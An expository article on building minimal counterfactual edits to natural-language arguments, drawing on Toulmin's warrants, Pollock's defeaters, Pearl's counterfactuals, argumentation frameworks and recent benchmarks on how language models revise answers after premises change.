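# Constructing minimal counterfactual edits to open-ended natural-language arguments

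## What it means to edit an argument minimally

A minimal counterfactual edit to an argument changes one thing the argument states and updates only what depends on it. The editor then checks what happens to the conclusion. Researchers who study language models make such edits to find out which reasons a model's answer depends on. Some kinds of reasoning are much harder to edit well than others.

Arithmetic is the easy case for minimal editing. Suppose a solution computes 3 + 5 = 8, 2 × 8 = 16, and 16 − 1 = 15. If an editor changes the first sum to 3 + 6, the results must become 9, 18, and 17. The editor has no further choices to make, and a calculator can reveal the mistake if the 16 is left in place.

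Now take an invented argument about a congestion charge:

> A city should charge drivers to enter the centre, because an official trial cut traffic by a fifth, less traffic means fewer asthma admissions, and the revenue will fund buses for poorer residents.

If an editor changes the last clause so that the revenue will repay debt instead of funding buses, readers will disagree about whether the city should still charge drivers. A reader who cares mostly about asthma will say yes, because the trial and the hospital admissions are unchanged. A reader who accepted the charge only because the buses made up for it will say no. The city treasurer may prefer the new version. None of them has misread the argument, because the text doesn't specify how much weight each reason carries, or whether the author offered the buses as one more benefit or as a reply to an anticipated objection.

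### Premises, warrants and defeaters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* follows the philosopher David Hitchcock in describing an argument as premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. The conclusion is the claim at issue, here that a city should charge drivers. The premises are the statements someone offers to support it, here everything after "because". The first two premises depend on each other. The fall in traffic matters because of asthma, and the asthma link matters only if a charge cuts traffic. The premise about buses could support the conclusion on its own.

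A warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from premises to conclusion. The term comes from Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) explains it through two questions that a challenger might ask someone who claims that Harry is a British subject. The challenger first asks what the claim is based on, and the answer is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger then asks how that supports the claim, and the answer is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. This second answer is the warrant, which people usually leave unspoken.

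Hitchcock also argues that one argument normally admits several warrants. For example, people say that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind this argument might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing, or marijuana alone. The wording fits all three, and Hitchcock considers it a mistake to ask which one is the argument's real assumption.

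This is where the trouble with the congestion charge comes from. One possible warrant is that a city should adopt a measure that improves public health at a tolerable cost. Another is that a city should adopt a measure that improves public health and compensates poorer residents for what it costs them. Both lead from the original premises to the original conclusion, so no reader of the original has to choose. Once the money goes to debt, the first warrant still applies and the second does not. (Even then the argument merely falls short of its conclusion, which is different from showing that the charge is a bad idea.)

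Arguments of this sort also fail differently from sums. John Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* that you cannot rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying a premise. Adding premises never takes a conclusion away, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* calls monotonicity. A defeasible argument supports its conclusion, but new information can remove that support even if every premise remains true. In Pollock's example, an observer who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. The conclusion is false, although the earlier observations are still true.

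Pollock calls the damaging information a defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to deny the conclusion, such as the black swan, or testimony from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion, but no reason to think the conclusion false. If Simon, whom everyone trusts, reports that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's testimony is no longer evidence, though he may have been right by accident. For the congestion charge, evidence that it would close half the shops in the centre would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that the trial ran in the school holidays, when traffic falls anyway, would be an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the charge's real effect unknown.

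One defeater can also cancel another. In Pollock's story, Simon's remark about Herbert restores the conclusion about white swans, so long as no black swan has turned up. The promise of buses may play a similar role in the congestion-charge argument. It weakens the obvious objection that the same fee takes a larger share of a small income than of a large one. An editor who replaces the buses with debt repayment may therefore restore that objection as well as remove a benefit, even though neither version states the objection.

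### Counterfactual edits and plausible alternatives

An editor could also meet the request for a debt-repaying city by writing the kind of argument that usually goes with debt, in which the council is close to insolvency, lenders are nervous, and a charge on drivers is the least painful new tax. The result might read very well, but it would be a plausible alternative text, not a counterfactual edit. Philosophers have a stock example of this difference.

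Most people accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, locates the difference in what the reader holds fixed. The first sentence keeps Kennedy's death as a known fact, so there must have been another killer. The second rolls history back, stops Oswald, and leaves open whether Kennedy dies. (Pearl credits the pair to Ernest Adams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* corrects the wording: Adams's sentences of 1970 were about whether Kennedy would be alive today.)

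*CoBe*, a benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, applies the contrast to editing. In its example text, Kennedy died, Oswald shot him, and Oswald probably acted alone. If a counterfactual edit stops Oswald, Kennedy lives. What the paper calls associational generation instead produces text that fits both Kennedy's death and Oswald's innocence, so it adds a second gunman. This changes the background fact that nobody else fired, which the edit gave no reason to change. Three leading models averaged 54% on the benchmark.

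Pearl's procedure for working out a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Infer the background (Pearl's term is abduction). Use what happened to work out the conditions behind it, such as the absence of a second gunman.
2. Intervene (action). Set the chosen element to its new value from outside. Oswald holds his fire, and the story need not explain why.
3. Work out the consequences (prediction). Run events forward from the inferred background and the new value. Kennedy lives.

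A model *M* contains equations that determine each variable from the others and from background conditions *u*. The counterfactual is defined by $Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$, where $M_x$ is *M* with only the equation for *X* replaced by *X* = *x*. This means that the value *Y* would have had if *X* had been *x* is the value *Y* takes in $M_x$.

It is easy to skip the first of Pearl's steps. In one of Raghavan and colleagues' examples, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and, due to the break, schedules surgery. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for a version in which the surgeon recommends physiotherapy instead, and it removed the fracture, which made the new decision sensible. An edit that follows Pearl's steps keeps the fracture, changes "due to" to "despite", and describes the staff as baffled by the decision. Arguments contain many such connecting words, so an editor who changes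 a premise has to check every "because" and "so" that links it to another claim.

In the congestion charge example, the first step is to list the argument's assumptions, such as that the council is free to spend the revenue as it likes. The second is to send the revenue to the city's creditors instead, without asking what sort of council would do that. The third is to work out the results: the city has less debt, there are no new buses, and poorer drivers pay the charge but get no bus service in return. The trial's finding stands because the trial has already happened, but it is less clear whether a permanent charge would still cut traffic by a fifth. If extra buses ran during the trial, which the text doesn't specify, a charge without them might reduce traffic less.

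That gap is a small instance of a problem that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. If someone had struck this match, it would have lit, but only if there was oxygen, the match was dry, and many other conditions held. The problem is deciding which facts to keep when we suppose that someone struck it. We cannot keep them all, since one of them is that the match never lit. If we keep just those that would still have held if someone had struck the match, we are explaining one counterfactual with another. Most theorists now look to context for help, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), which borrows an example from W. V. Quine. If the conversation is about Caesar's brutality, we can say that he would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge in the Korean War, but if it is about his weaponry, we can say that he would have used catapults.

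Even when the background is agreed, Pearl's procedure is not enough for editing an argument. Its equations describe how some events cause others, but no such equation links "the revenue will repay debt" to "a city should charge drivers". That inference depends on a warrant, and different readers supply different warrants.

### Small in words, small in meaning

"Minimal" has two senses here. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, start from a standard definition. Given a text *x* and a model *f* that assigns it a label, a counterfactual is the closest text *x′* to which the model gives a different label:

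$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Which edit counts as minimal then depends on the distance measure *d*. Kalyvas and colleagues hold that no single measure captures textual similarity, so they use two. One is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. The other compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Much of the field relies on the first kind. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines similarity as editing effort, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that researchers often treat high textual similarity as the sign of a minimal edit.

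The number of words changed is a poor sign of how much an argument has changed. In the congestion-charge argument, replacing "cut" with "raised" changes one word in thirty-three, so that the official trial raised traffic by a fifth. This reverses the first premise and makes the asthma premise count against the charge, and the "because" no longer makes sense. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives a scientific example in which replacing 273 K with 298 K changes two characters but takes the temperature from the freezing point of water to that of a warm room.

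Now rewrite the whole thing:

> Drivers should pay to enter the town centre. When the authorities tried this, traffic fell by a fifth. Less traffic means fewer people in hospital with asthma, and the revenue will fund bus services for people on low incomes.

A rewrite can change almost every phrase of an argument and keep the same premises and conclusion. Tran (2026) measured how closely changes in wording track changes in meaning in *perturber*, a software tool that makes small changes to text which are meant to preserve its meaning. A language model judged whether 313 pairs of original and altered text meant the same. Rewrites by another model had a median edit distance of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical, but the judge still generally classified them as the same question. Across all the pairs, the correlation between edit distance and the judge's verdict was −0.37, so bigger rewrites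 lost the meaning somewhat more often, but distance was a weak guide. The judge may have been lenient, since it passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

Counting words can even favour the wrong edit. The shortest edit that redirects the revenue swaps "fund buses" for "repay debt". But the city would then "repay debt for poorer residents", which sounds like a scheme to pay off poor people's loans.

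Pearl's sense of minimal avoids this problem because it applies to changes in the model of the situation, not to how similar two situations look. If Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that a world in which Nixon pressed the button but someone had disconnected the switch would look far more like the actual one. But pressing the button does not require a disconnected switch, so that world contains a second change. An editor makes the same mistake by sending the revenue to debt and then adding that the city's buses are already free. The new conclusion stays close to the old one, but readers can no longer tell what role the bus money played in the argument.

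### What the edits are for

A language model's explanation of its answer may be fluent but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't give the reasons that produced the answer. Counterfactual edits offer a check based on the model's behaviour. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten models label film reviews as positive or negative, and label pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Each model then tried to change its own label by editing the text as little as possible, and labelled the edited text afresh. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the prompt required a model to name the key evidence for its label first, the edits changed fewer words and were closer to what human annotators had marked as important. But they also changed the label less often, which suggests that a sensible-looking edit can miss what the model was relying on.

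Those models searched for whatever change would flip a label. With an argument, the editor usually chooses a reason first, then alters it to see whether the answer changes. For example, an editor might ask a model whether the city should charge drivers, change the proposal so that the revenue goes to debt, and ask again. If the model gives fairness to poorer residents as its main reason but answers yes both times, that reason probably affected the answer less than the explanation implied. Researchers apply the same test to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Kalyvas and colleagues regard such results as useful evidence about behaviour but warn against treating them as a direct view of a model's internal reasoning.

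If the answer does change, the cause may be the buses or the wording. Tran gives twelve cases in which a small change to a multiple-choice science question, such as a typo or a doubled space, turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model, but average accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. An editor who swaps buses for debt therefore also needs a control edit that should not change the answer, such as the reworded argument about motorists.

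## Arguments whose conclusion after an edit can be computed

For some arguments, a formal operator can compute the new conclusion from the edited premises, as addition computes a sum. There is no such rule for what the congestion-charge argument should conclude once the buses are gone. Logic supplies operators for material much closer to ordinary argument than sums are, including cases where a reason is removed and the conclusion rightly stays.

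### Withdrawing a premise

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, define the operator for one kind of edit, the removal of support. Let $E_0$ be all the facts and rules in play, and let *R* be the ones that someone withdraws. The remaining evidence is $E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$, and the correct answer to a question *q* is now

$$y_1 = f_D(\mathrm{Cl}_D(E_1), q)$$

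Here $\mathrm{Cl}_D(E_1)$ is the closure of the remaining evidence, which is everything that follows from it under the inference rules of task *D*, and $f_D$ extracts the answer to *q* from that closure. The same formula gives the original answer $y_0$ when $E_0$ replaces $E_1$. The formula does not use the old answer or the reasoning that led to it.

Withdrawing a statement is also different from denying it. If someone withdraws "Milo is a cat", Milo may still be a cat, so the right answer to "Is Milo an animal?" may change from true to unknown, but not to false. In one logic puzzle, two models correctly wrote that the remaining evidence did not establish a statement, but then answered that the statement was false.

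In the researchers' simplest task, the answer is whichever of three candidates has priority, or the highest scorer if none does. For example, if A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, the answer is B. Withdrawing B's priority doesn't change the answer, because B also has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the original answer would still have been B, but the same edit would have changed it to A. Whether the edit changes the answer here depends only on the scores, which the edit leaves alone.

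Park and colleagues wrote 500 test cases in both versions, with and without some irrelevant numbers, and gave them to ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the question, read that the priority no longer held, and answered again. The first answers were almost all correct. On the second answer, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. When they wrote a brief reason before answering, accuracy rose to 74.5% on the cases where the answer should stay the same and fell slightly, to 91.8%, on the cases where it should change.

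The averages combine very different results from individual models. OLMo-3-7B kept the right answer in 0.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Model size explains only part of this difference, since Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer in 91.1% of cases and Qwen3-14B in just 17.1%.

The models' written reasons suggest what went wrong. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the top score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X instead, saying it had "the highest score at 774". They had excluded S when it lost priority. A model that does this always gets the answer-changing version right, because there the best of the other candidates is the winner. The mistake that produced the 46.7% may therefore also have contributed to the 93.1%, and a test with only answer-changing edits would not have revealed it.

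Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised their score on the answer-preserving cases by 8.6 percentage points. Training them on the task raised it by 44.5 points, but the trained models gained only 2 to 6 points on similar cases in other tasks.

### Four small edits and three ways to go wrong

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, builds a wider range of edits on two existing collections of logic puzzles, FOLIO and ProofWriter. A puzzle gives some premises in English and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The model answers, sees the premises again with one small change, and answers again. There are four kinds of change:

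- Support insertion adds a premise that establishes the statement.
- Defeating-fact insertion adds a fact that overturns the earlier answer.
- Support removal deletes a premise that the earlier answer needed.
- Irrelevant-fact addition adds something with no bearing on the answer, so it serves as a control edit.

Dhanda adds separate measures because accuracy after the edit does not distinguish a model that never updates its answer from one that updates it at random. Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the right answers before and after the edit, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the model's answers.

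$$\text{Inertia} = P(s_1 = s_0 \text{ given that } r_1 \neq r_0 \text{ and } s_0 = r_0)$$

$$\text{Over-flip} = P(s_1 \neq s_0 \text{ given that } r_1 = r_0 \text{ and } s_0 = r_0)$$

Inertia is how often a model keeps an answer that it should change, and over-flipping is how often it changes an answer that it should keep. Both are measured only on episodes in which the model's first answer was right. Abstention is the share of all second answers that are "uncertain".

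| Model | Episodes | Right before | Right after | Inertia | Over-flip | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The smallest model never over-flipped, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit, as the last column shows. This also gave it a perfect score on support removal, where the right answer is always "uncertain". Park and colleagues point out this gap in DeltaLogic, which has no case where the conclusion still holds after support is removed. Qwen3-1.7B got every support insertion right, but it wrongly kept its old conclusion after every support removal and defeating fact.

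Whether a model updates too little or too much seems to depend on the material at least as much as on the model. One of the two studies found models abandoning good answers, and the other found them keeping bad ones. Both tested Qwen3-4B, which did poorly on ProofWriter in each study. It failed every support removal in DeltaLogic, and on Park and colleagues' cases it was right only 15.4% of the time when the answer should become unknown. On the priority task, the same model switched correctly in every case that called for a switch, but it also switched in most of the cases that did not.

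DeltaLogic's percentages are rough. Dhanda ran the models on ordinary processors and so completed only 20 or 30 episodes for each, so one episode changes a model's accuracy by three to five percentage points. The inertia figures are based on even fewer episodes, and all four models are tiny by 2026 standards. The definitions of inertia and over-flipping are more lasting than the measurements, and an editor can use them wherever the right answer after the edit is known.

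### Arguments as nodes, attacks as arrows

Debates about policy contain objections and replies, which the puzzles above mostly lack. Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to compute with them in 1995. In an abstract argumentation framework, each argument is a node and each attack is an arrow from one node to another. The framework ignores what the arguments are about. Each argument gets one of three labels: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, write the labelling rule as an equation for each argument *A*:

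$$f_A = \begin{cases} \text{in} & \text{if every attacker of } A \text{ is out} \\ \text{out} & \text{if at least one attacker of } A \text{ is in} \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take three arguments about the congestion charge:

- A: The city should charge drivers, because the trial cut traffic by a fifth.
- B: The trial ran in the school holidays, when traffic falls anyway.
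- C: Council records show that the trial ran in October.

Suppose argument C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C is in (accepted). B is therefore out (rejected), and A is in because its only attacker is out. If an editor deletes C, B comes in and A goes out. If the editor instead keeps C and adds D, which attacks C on the grounds that the records describe a different trial, then D is in and C is out, so B is again in and A is out. This graph represents Pollock's story of Simon and Herbert in a form that a computer can evaluate, and every edit to it has a definite result.

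But the result is definite only once the user has picked a convention. Suppose that B and C attack each other because each side has its own evidence about the dates. The rule then permits three labellings: C in, B out and A in; B in, with C and A out; or all three undecided. Grounded semantics, the usual cautious convention, uses the labelling that accepts the fewest arguments, so A ends up undecided. A more generous convention accepts any argument that at least one labelling marks as in, so it accepts A.

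### Two reasons that would each be enough

Now suppose A has a second defence, E, which is that the council compared traffic with the same weeks a year earlier. The first defence, C, is still that the trial ran in October. Either one defeats B, the objection about school holidays. If an editor deletes only one of them, the other keeps B out and A stays in. Deleting both puts A out, so an editor who tests one defence at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

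Philosophers call this overdetermination. The but-for test fails here because it checks only whether the result would have been different without a single cause. Liu and colleagues replace it with a test based on interventions. As in Pearl's models, an intervention replaces an argument's equation with a fixed label, and it may do this for several arguments at once. Setting both C and E to out makes A out, so the pair counts as a cause of A's acceptance. The test also requires that neither C nor E pass alone, which keeps unnecessary arguments out of the cause.

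Overdetermination also turns up in the puzzles that language models find hard. In one ProofWriter-style example, blue people are quiet, kind people are quiet, and Anne is both blue and kind. If someone withdraws the fact that she is blue, she is still quiet because she is kind. Park and colleagues' models got answer-preserving cases of this type right 28.6% of the time without written reasoning, and 41.2% with it. (They had also found the original puzzles difficult, with 52.7% right before any withdrawal.)

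A related problem arises when removing one reason lets another take its place. Suppose that, instead of E, a council officer recalls that the trial did run in the holidays, but says that she compared it with the same holidays a year before. The October records attack both her recollection and the original objection, so her recollection is out while the records stand. If the records are deleted, her recollection comes in, answers the objection, and keeps A in. By the but-for test, the records therefore made no difference, even though nothing else was answering the objection. Liu and colleagues solve this by letting the test hold some arguments, which they call witnesses, at their actual labels. If the officer's recollection is held at out, deleting the records puts A out, so the records count as a cause.

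The definition requires only that some suitable set of witnesses exists, and the paper leaves what such witnesses look like to later work. In a small graph one can try every possible set, but an editor working on prose has to think of the dormant reason before trying it.

Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Alfano and colleagues, who search the labellings the graph already permits for one that changes the given argument's label and as few others as possible. The chain from C to B to A permits only one labelling, so this search finds no counterfactual. Liu and colleagues can still work out what would happen without C, because their intervention changes the equations first.

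### Arguments with strengths

Quantitative bipolar argumentation lets arguments vary in strength, rather than only labelling them in, out or undecided. It gives each argument an initial strength and connects arguments with arrows for support or attack. A formula then computes their final strengths from the initial ones and the arrows.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) illustrates this with a trader deciding whether to buy or sell. Buying starts with strength 1 and selling with strength 5. A market condition of strength 1 supports buying and attacks selling. A deliberately simple formula adds the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers, so buying ends at 1 + 1 = 2 and selling at 5 − 1 = 4, and the trader sells. Adding an argument of strength 3 against selling lowers it to 4 − 3 = 1, below buying's 2, so the trader buys.

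To explain a switch in ranking when several things change at once, Kampik and colleagues separate changes that would have been enough to cause the switch without the others from changes whose reversal would restore the old ranking while the others stay. The two groups can differ for the reasons already seen with C and E.

One can also run the calculation backwards to find the smallest edit that produces a desired result. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, measure the size of an edit by the total change in initial strengths, not the number of words changed. This total is $\sum_x |\delta(x) - \tau(x)|$, where $\tau(x)$ is the old initial strength of argument *x* and $\delta(x)$ is the new one. In the trader example, if the market condition has strength *a*, buying ends at 1 + *a* and selling at 5 − *a*. Buying wins once *a* is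 greater than 2, which takes a change of just over 1. Raising the initial strength of buying or lowering that of selling would take a change of more than 2, because each affects only one side, whereas the market condition affects both.

Sometimes no such edit exists. The ranking cannot change if the editor may alter only arguments with no path to either option. The editor also cannot reverse the ranking of two options that have exactly the same attackers and supporters without changing the options' own strengths, at least under the common formulas that Kampik and colleagues examine. Their search program almost always found a solution when it could adjust every argument, but was less reliable when it could adjust only some. They tested it on graphs with random strengths because no public collection of such graphs exists.

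### The fewest additions that rescue a claim

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this kind of search. Its arguments are built from premises, strict rules that hold without exception, defeasible rules that allow exceptions, and preferences that help decide which attacks succeed. In the "defence" task, the model receives a set of these arguments in which a claim is under attack, and must add material that makes the claim justified. A program inserts the additions and recomputes every claim's status. Any answer that works within the task's limits counts as correct, even if nobody anticipated it.

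Economy counts too. For each problem the generator records *m*, the smallest number of additions that it could show to be enough. A successful answer with *n* additions scores

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

and one with more than 2*m* additions fails outright. The recorded minimum applies only to the kinds of addition that the generator considered, and a cleverer one might do better. It also depends on what the rules of the exercise allow. In 120 pairs of problems that differed only in whether the model could add strict rules, permission to do so lowered the minimum by one addition in 112 pairs and by two in the other eight.

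The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the benchmark's 1,440 problems, which span twelve tasks. Finding an edit that works is evidently a different skill from working out what an edit does. After training on fresh problems, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 24.4% to 80.0% on the tasks that involve building a change, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on those that involve analysing an argument, including working out what follows from a given change.

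Each problem also specifies how the model should compare two conflicting lines of reasoning. Under the last-link convention, it compares the final defeasible step in each, while under the weakest-link convention a weak early step can count against the whole chain. The same arguments can yield different conclusions under the two conventions, and people who write about congestion charges don't state which one they are using.

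### What the structure takes for granted

The programs above take as input a structure that someone has already extracted from a text or invented. Park and colleagues note that open-ended answers would need criteria for identifying support and for deciding whether a response is still justified. Deveci and colleagues made nearly all their tasks symbolic so that a program could check the answers exactly.

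The retraction formula subtracts from a list of premises, so the list must be complete. Suppose a reader of the congestion-charge argument also believes that drivers should pay for the delays they cause, wherever the money goes. If that premise is on the list, the conclusion still holds after an edit removes the buses, but it may fail if the premise is left out. The premise isn't in the text, and applying the formula won't reveal that it is missing.

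The graph methods need a fixed set of attacks. Deleting C removes C's arrows and leaves the rest in place. When an editor replaces the buses with debt repayment, however, it is unclear which arrows the original graph had. If the point about buses was meant to answer the unstated objection about fairness, the graph needs a node for that objection and an arrow from the buses to it. If the buses were just one more benefit, there is no such arrow. There may also be a new objection to debt repayment. Each choice gives a different graph, and the program will label whichever one it is given.

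Strengths are harder still, because the original text can fit many sets of numbers. Suppose that, under the trader's formula, the city should charge drivers if the total is above zero, and that the fairness objection subtracts 4 and the buses add 2. A reader who gives the asthma argument a strength of 5 gets a total of 3, which falls to 1 when the edit removes the buses. A reader who gives it a strength of 3 gets a total of 1, which falls to −1. Both readers endorse the original argument and calculate correctly, but only the first still supports the charge after the edit.

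## Finding the premises and unstated assumptions to edit

The formal methods all start from a list of premises and links, and prose doesn't come with one. Researchers in argument mining try to extract that list automatically. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, a collection of 46 tests of argument skills for language models, describe the usual steps:

1. Separate the units that play a part in an argument from the rest of the text. A unit may be shorter or longer than a sentence.
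2. Label each unit's role, such as claim or premise.
3. Decide which units belong to the same argument.
4. Decide whether one unit supports or attacks another.

The congestion-charge sentence splits easily into a claim and three supporting premises, but splitting it doesn't show whether the premises depend on one another or which assumptions the author left unstated.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) try to supply both in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*. Their system prompts a language model to list the units, pick the main conclusion and find the units that support or attack it. It then repeats the search for each of those units. A later prompt separates linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, which each support it alone. (The premises about traffic and asthma are linked.) Further prompts have the model identify the unstated premises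 behind each link and check which attacks are undercutting.

Other systems divide the work differently. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found no standard set of tasks or names for them. The labels also vary a good deal between fields such as law and politics. Even within ArgBench, a dataset of student essays has three kinds of unit and a dataset of newspaper editorials has six, including anecdotes.

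### How well current systems do each step

Many of the scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses right answers or adds wrong ones. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested how well models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell whether a text argues for or against a thesis.

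| Step | Material | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the units, exact boundaries required | Web texts | F1 0.27 | Ajjour and colleagues |
| Find the units | Textbook arguments | F1 0.76 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find the main conclusion | Textbook arguments | 92.5% right | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Link premises to conclusions | Textbook arguments | 80.6% right | Pirozelli and colleagues |
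| Choose between for and against | Debate websites | 91.9% right | Pietroń and colleagues |
| Choose between for, against and no argument | Online comments | 78.0% right | Pietroń and colleagues |

The 0.27 came from a model that Ajjour and colleagues had trained on that task. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that had the best overall results in the study, scored 0.21 without training on it. The scores are low partly because a unit counts only if its boundaries match the annotators' exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues ran their system on student essays under the same rule, it scored 0.33 for units and close to zero for links, since a link between two misplaced units also counts as wrong. Given the correct units, the system scored 0.23 for links.

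An editor can ignore most boundary disputes, such as whether a unit begins at "because" or at "an official trial". Merged units are more of a problem. On the textbook arguments, the system often merged sentences that the textbook had split in two, and Pirozelli and colleagues accept that both versions can be valid. But "an official trial cut traffic by a fifth" contains two things to edit, who ran the trial and what it found. An editor who treats the clause as one unit might change both and count it as one edit.

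People disagree about these labels too. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), annotators agreed 76.6% of the time on whether one statement supported another, attacked it or did neither. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), an earlier version of the GPT-5.2 study, Pietroń and colleagues re-examined comments on the minimum wage where models and annotators had disagreed. Some of the errors were the annotators', and correcting for them would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. Other errors were the models' own. For example, models had trouble detecting implicit criticism, which could matter for the congestion-charge argument if the buses are there to answer an unstated objection.

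### Critical questions as places to edit

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common type of everyday argument. The best-known catalogue, by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno (2008), has about 60 of them and attaches critical questions that a listener might ask before accepting the conclusion. In an argument from expert opinion, someone is an expert in a field and asserts a claim that belongs to it, so the claim is plausibly true. Suppose the author had backed up the asthma premise this way:

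> Dr Marsh, a lung specialist, says that less traffic means fewer asthma admissions.

The scheme has six critical questions, and each one marks a place where an edit would weaken the argument:

| Critical question | Edit |
|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | "a lung specialist" becomes "a trainee lung specialist" |
| Is she an expert in the right field? | "a lung specialist" becomes "a knee surgeon" |
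| What did she say that implies the claim? | She says only that traffic fumes irritate the lungs |
| Is she personally reliable? | Add that she owns shares in the company that makes the cameras |
| Do other experts agree? | Add that most lung specialists think she is wrong |
| Does she have evidence? | Add that she has not looked at any admissions figures |

These edits weaken the argument in different ways. Turning Dr Marsh into a knee surgeon makes one of the scheme's premises false. Giving her shares in the camera company leaves both premises true but adds an undercutting defeater, like Simon's remark about Herbert. The disagreement among specialists is both an undercutting and a rebutting defeater. If the argument had separate evidence on asthma, none of the other five edits would weaken it much.

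Language models can write critical questions when they are given the argument's scheme. The system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which won a competition for this task, gives a model a text's schemes and their template questions. The model generates critical questions, and another prompt selects the best three. Recognising the scheme is harder. When Ajjour and colleagues gave three open-weight models a few examples in the prompt, the models scored between 0.23 and 0.26 at choosing one of seven scheme labels. They scored between 0.78 and 0.91 at choosing the right warrant from a pair, though guessing correctly is easier with two options than with seven.

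### Recovering a warrant by arguing the other side

Most arguments leave many of their premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model system to reconstruct 3,175 arguments, some from debating handbooks and newspaper debates and others written by models. A second model classified, on average, about 41% of the premises in a reconstruction as unstated.

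People asked to write down an argument's missing premises give answers that vary widely in depth and content. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) narrowed the choice in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. One online comment they used argues that it should be illegal to declaw your cat, because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. Crowdworkers had to suppose that the same reason supported the opposite claim, that declawing should be legal, and write down what would connect the two, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". Workers then changed that sentence as little as possible so that it supported the original claim, which gives "most house cats face enemies". The changed sentence is the warrant and the one it came from is the alternative warrant, so the pair is already a minimal edit to an assumption that the comment's author never stated.

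The method finds an assumption that the argument depends on, but there may be others. Habernal and colleagues also suggest the warrant that declawing goes against nature, which would still hold if house cats had no enemies.

Here is a complete item from the dataset:

- Debate: Is marijuana a gateway drug? A short description asks whether it leads people to more dangerous drugs and is therefore too dangerous to legalise.
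- Reason: Milk isn't a gateway drug even though most people drink it as children.
- Claim: Marijuana is not a gateway drug.
- Warrant: Milk is similar to marijuana.
- Alternative warrant: Milk is not marijuana.

The task is to find what the author must have assumed, so the right answer here is a silly statement even though the wrong answer is true. The alternative warrant can also be weak. The fact that milk is not marijuana undercuts the analogy, but it is not evidence that marijuana is a gateway drug. Habernal and colleagues allow this because they require only that the alternative connect the reason to the opposite claim, however weakly.

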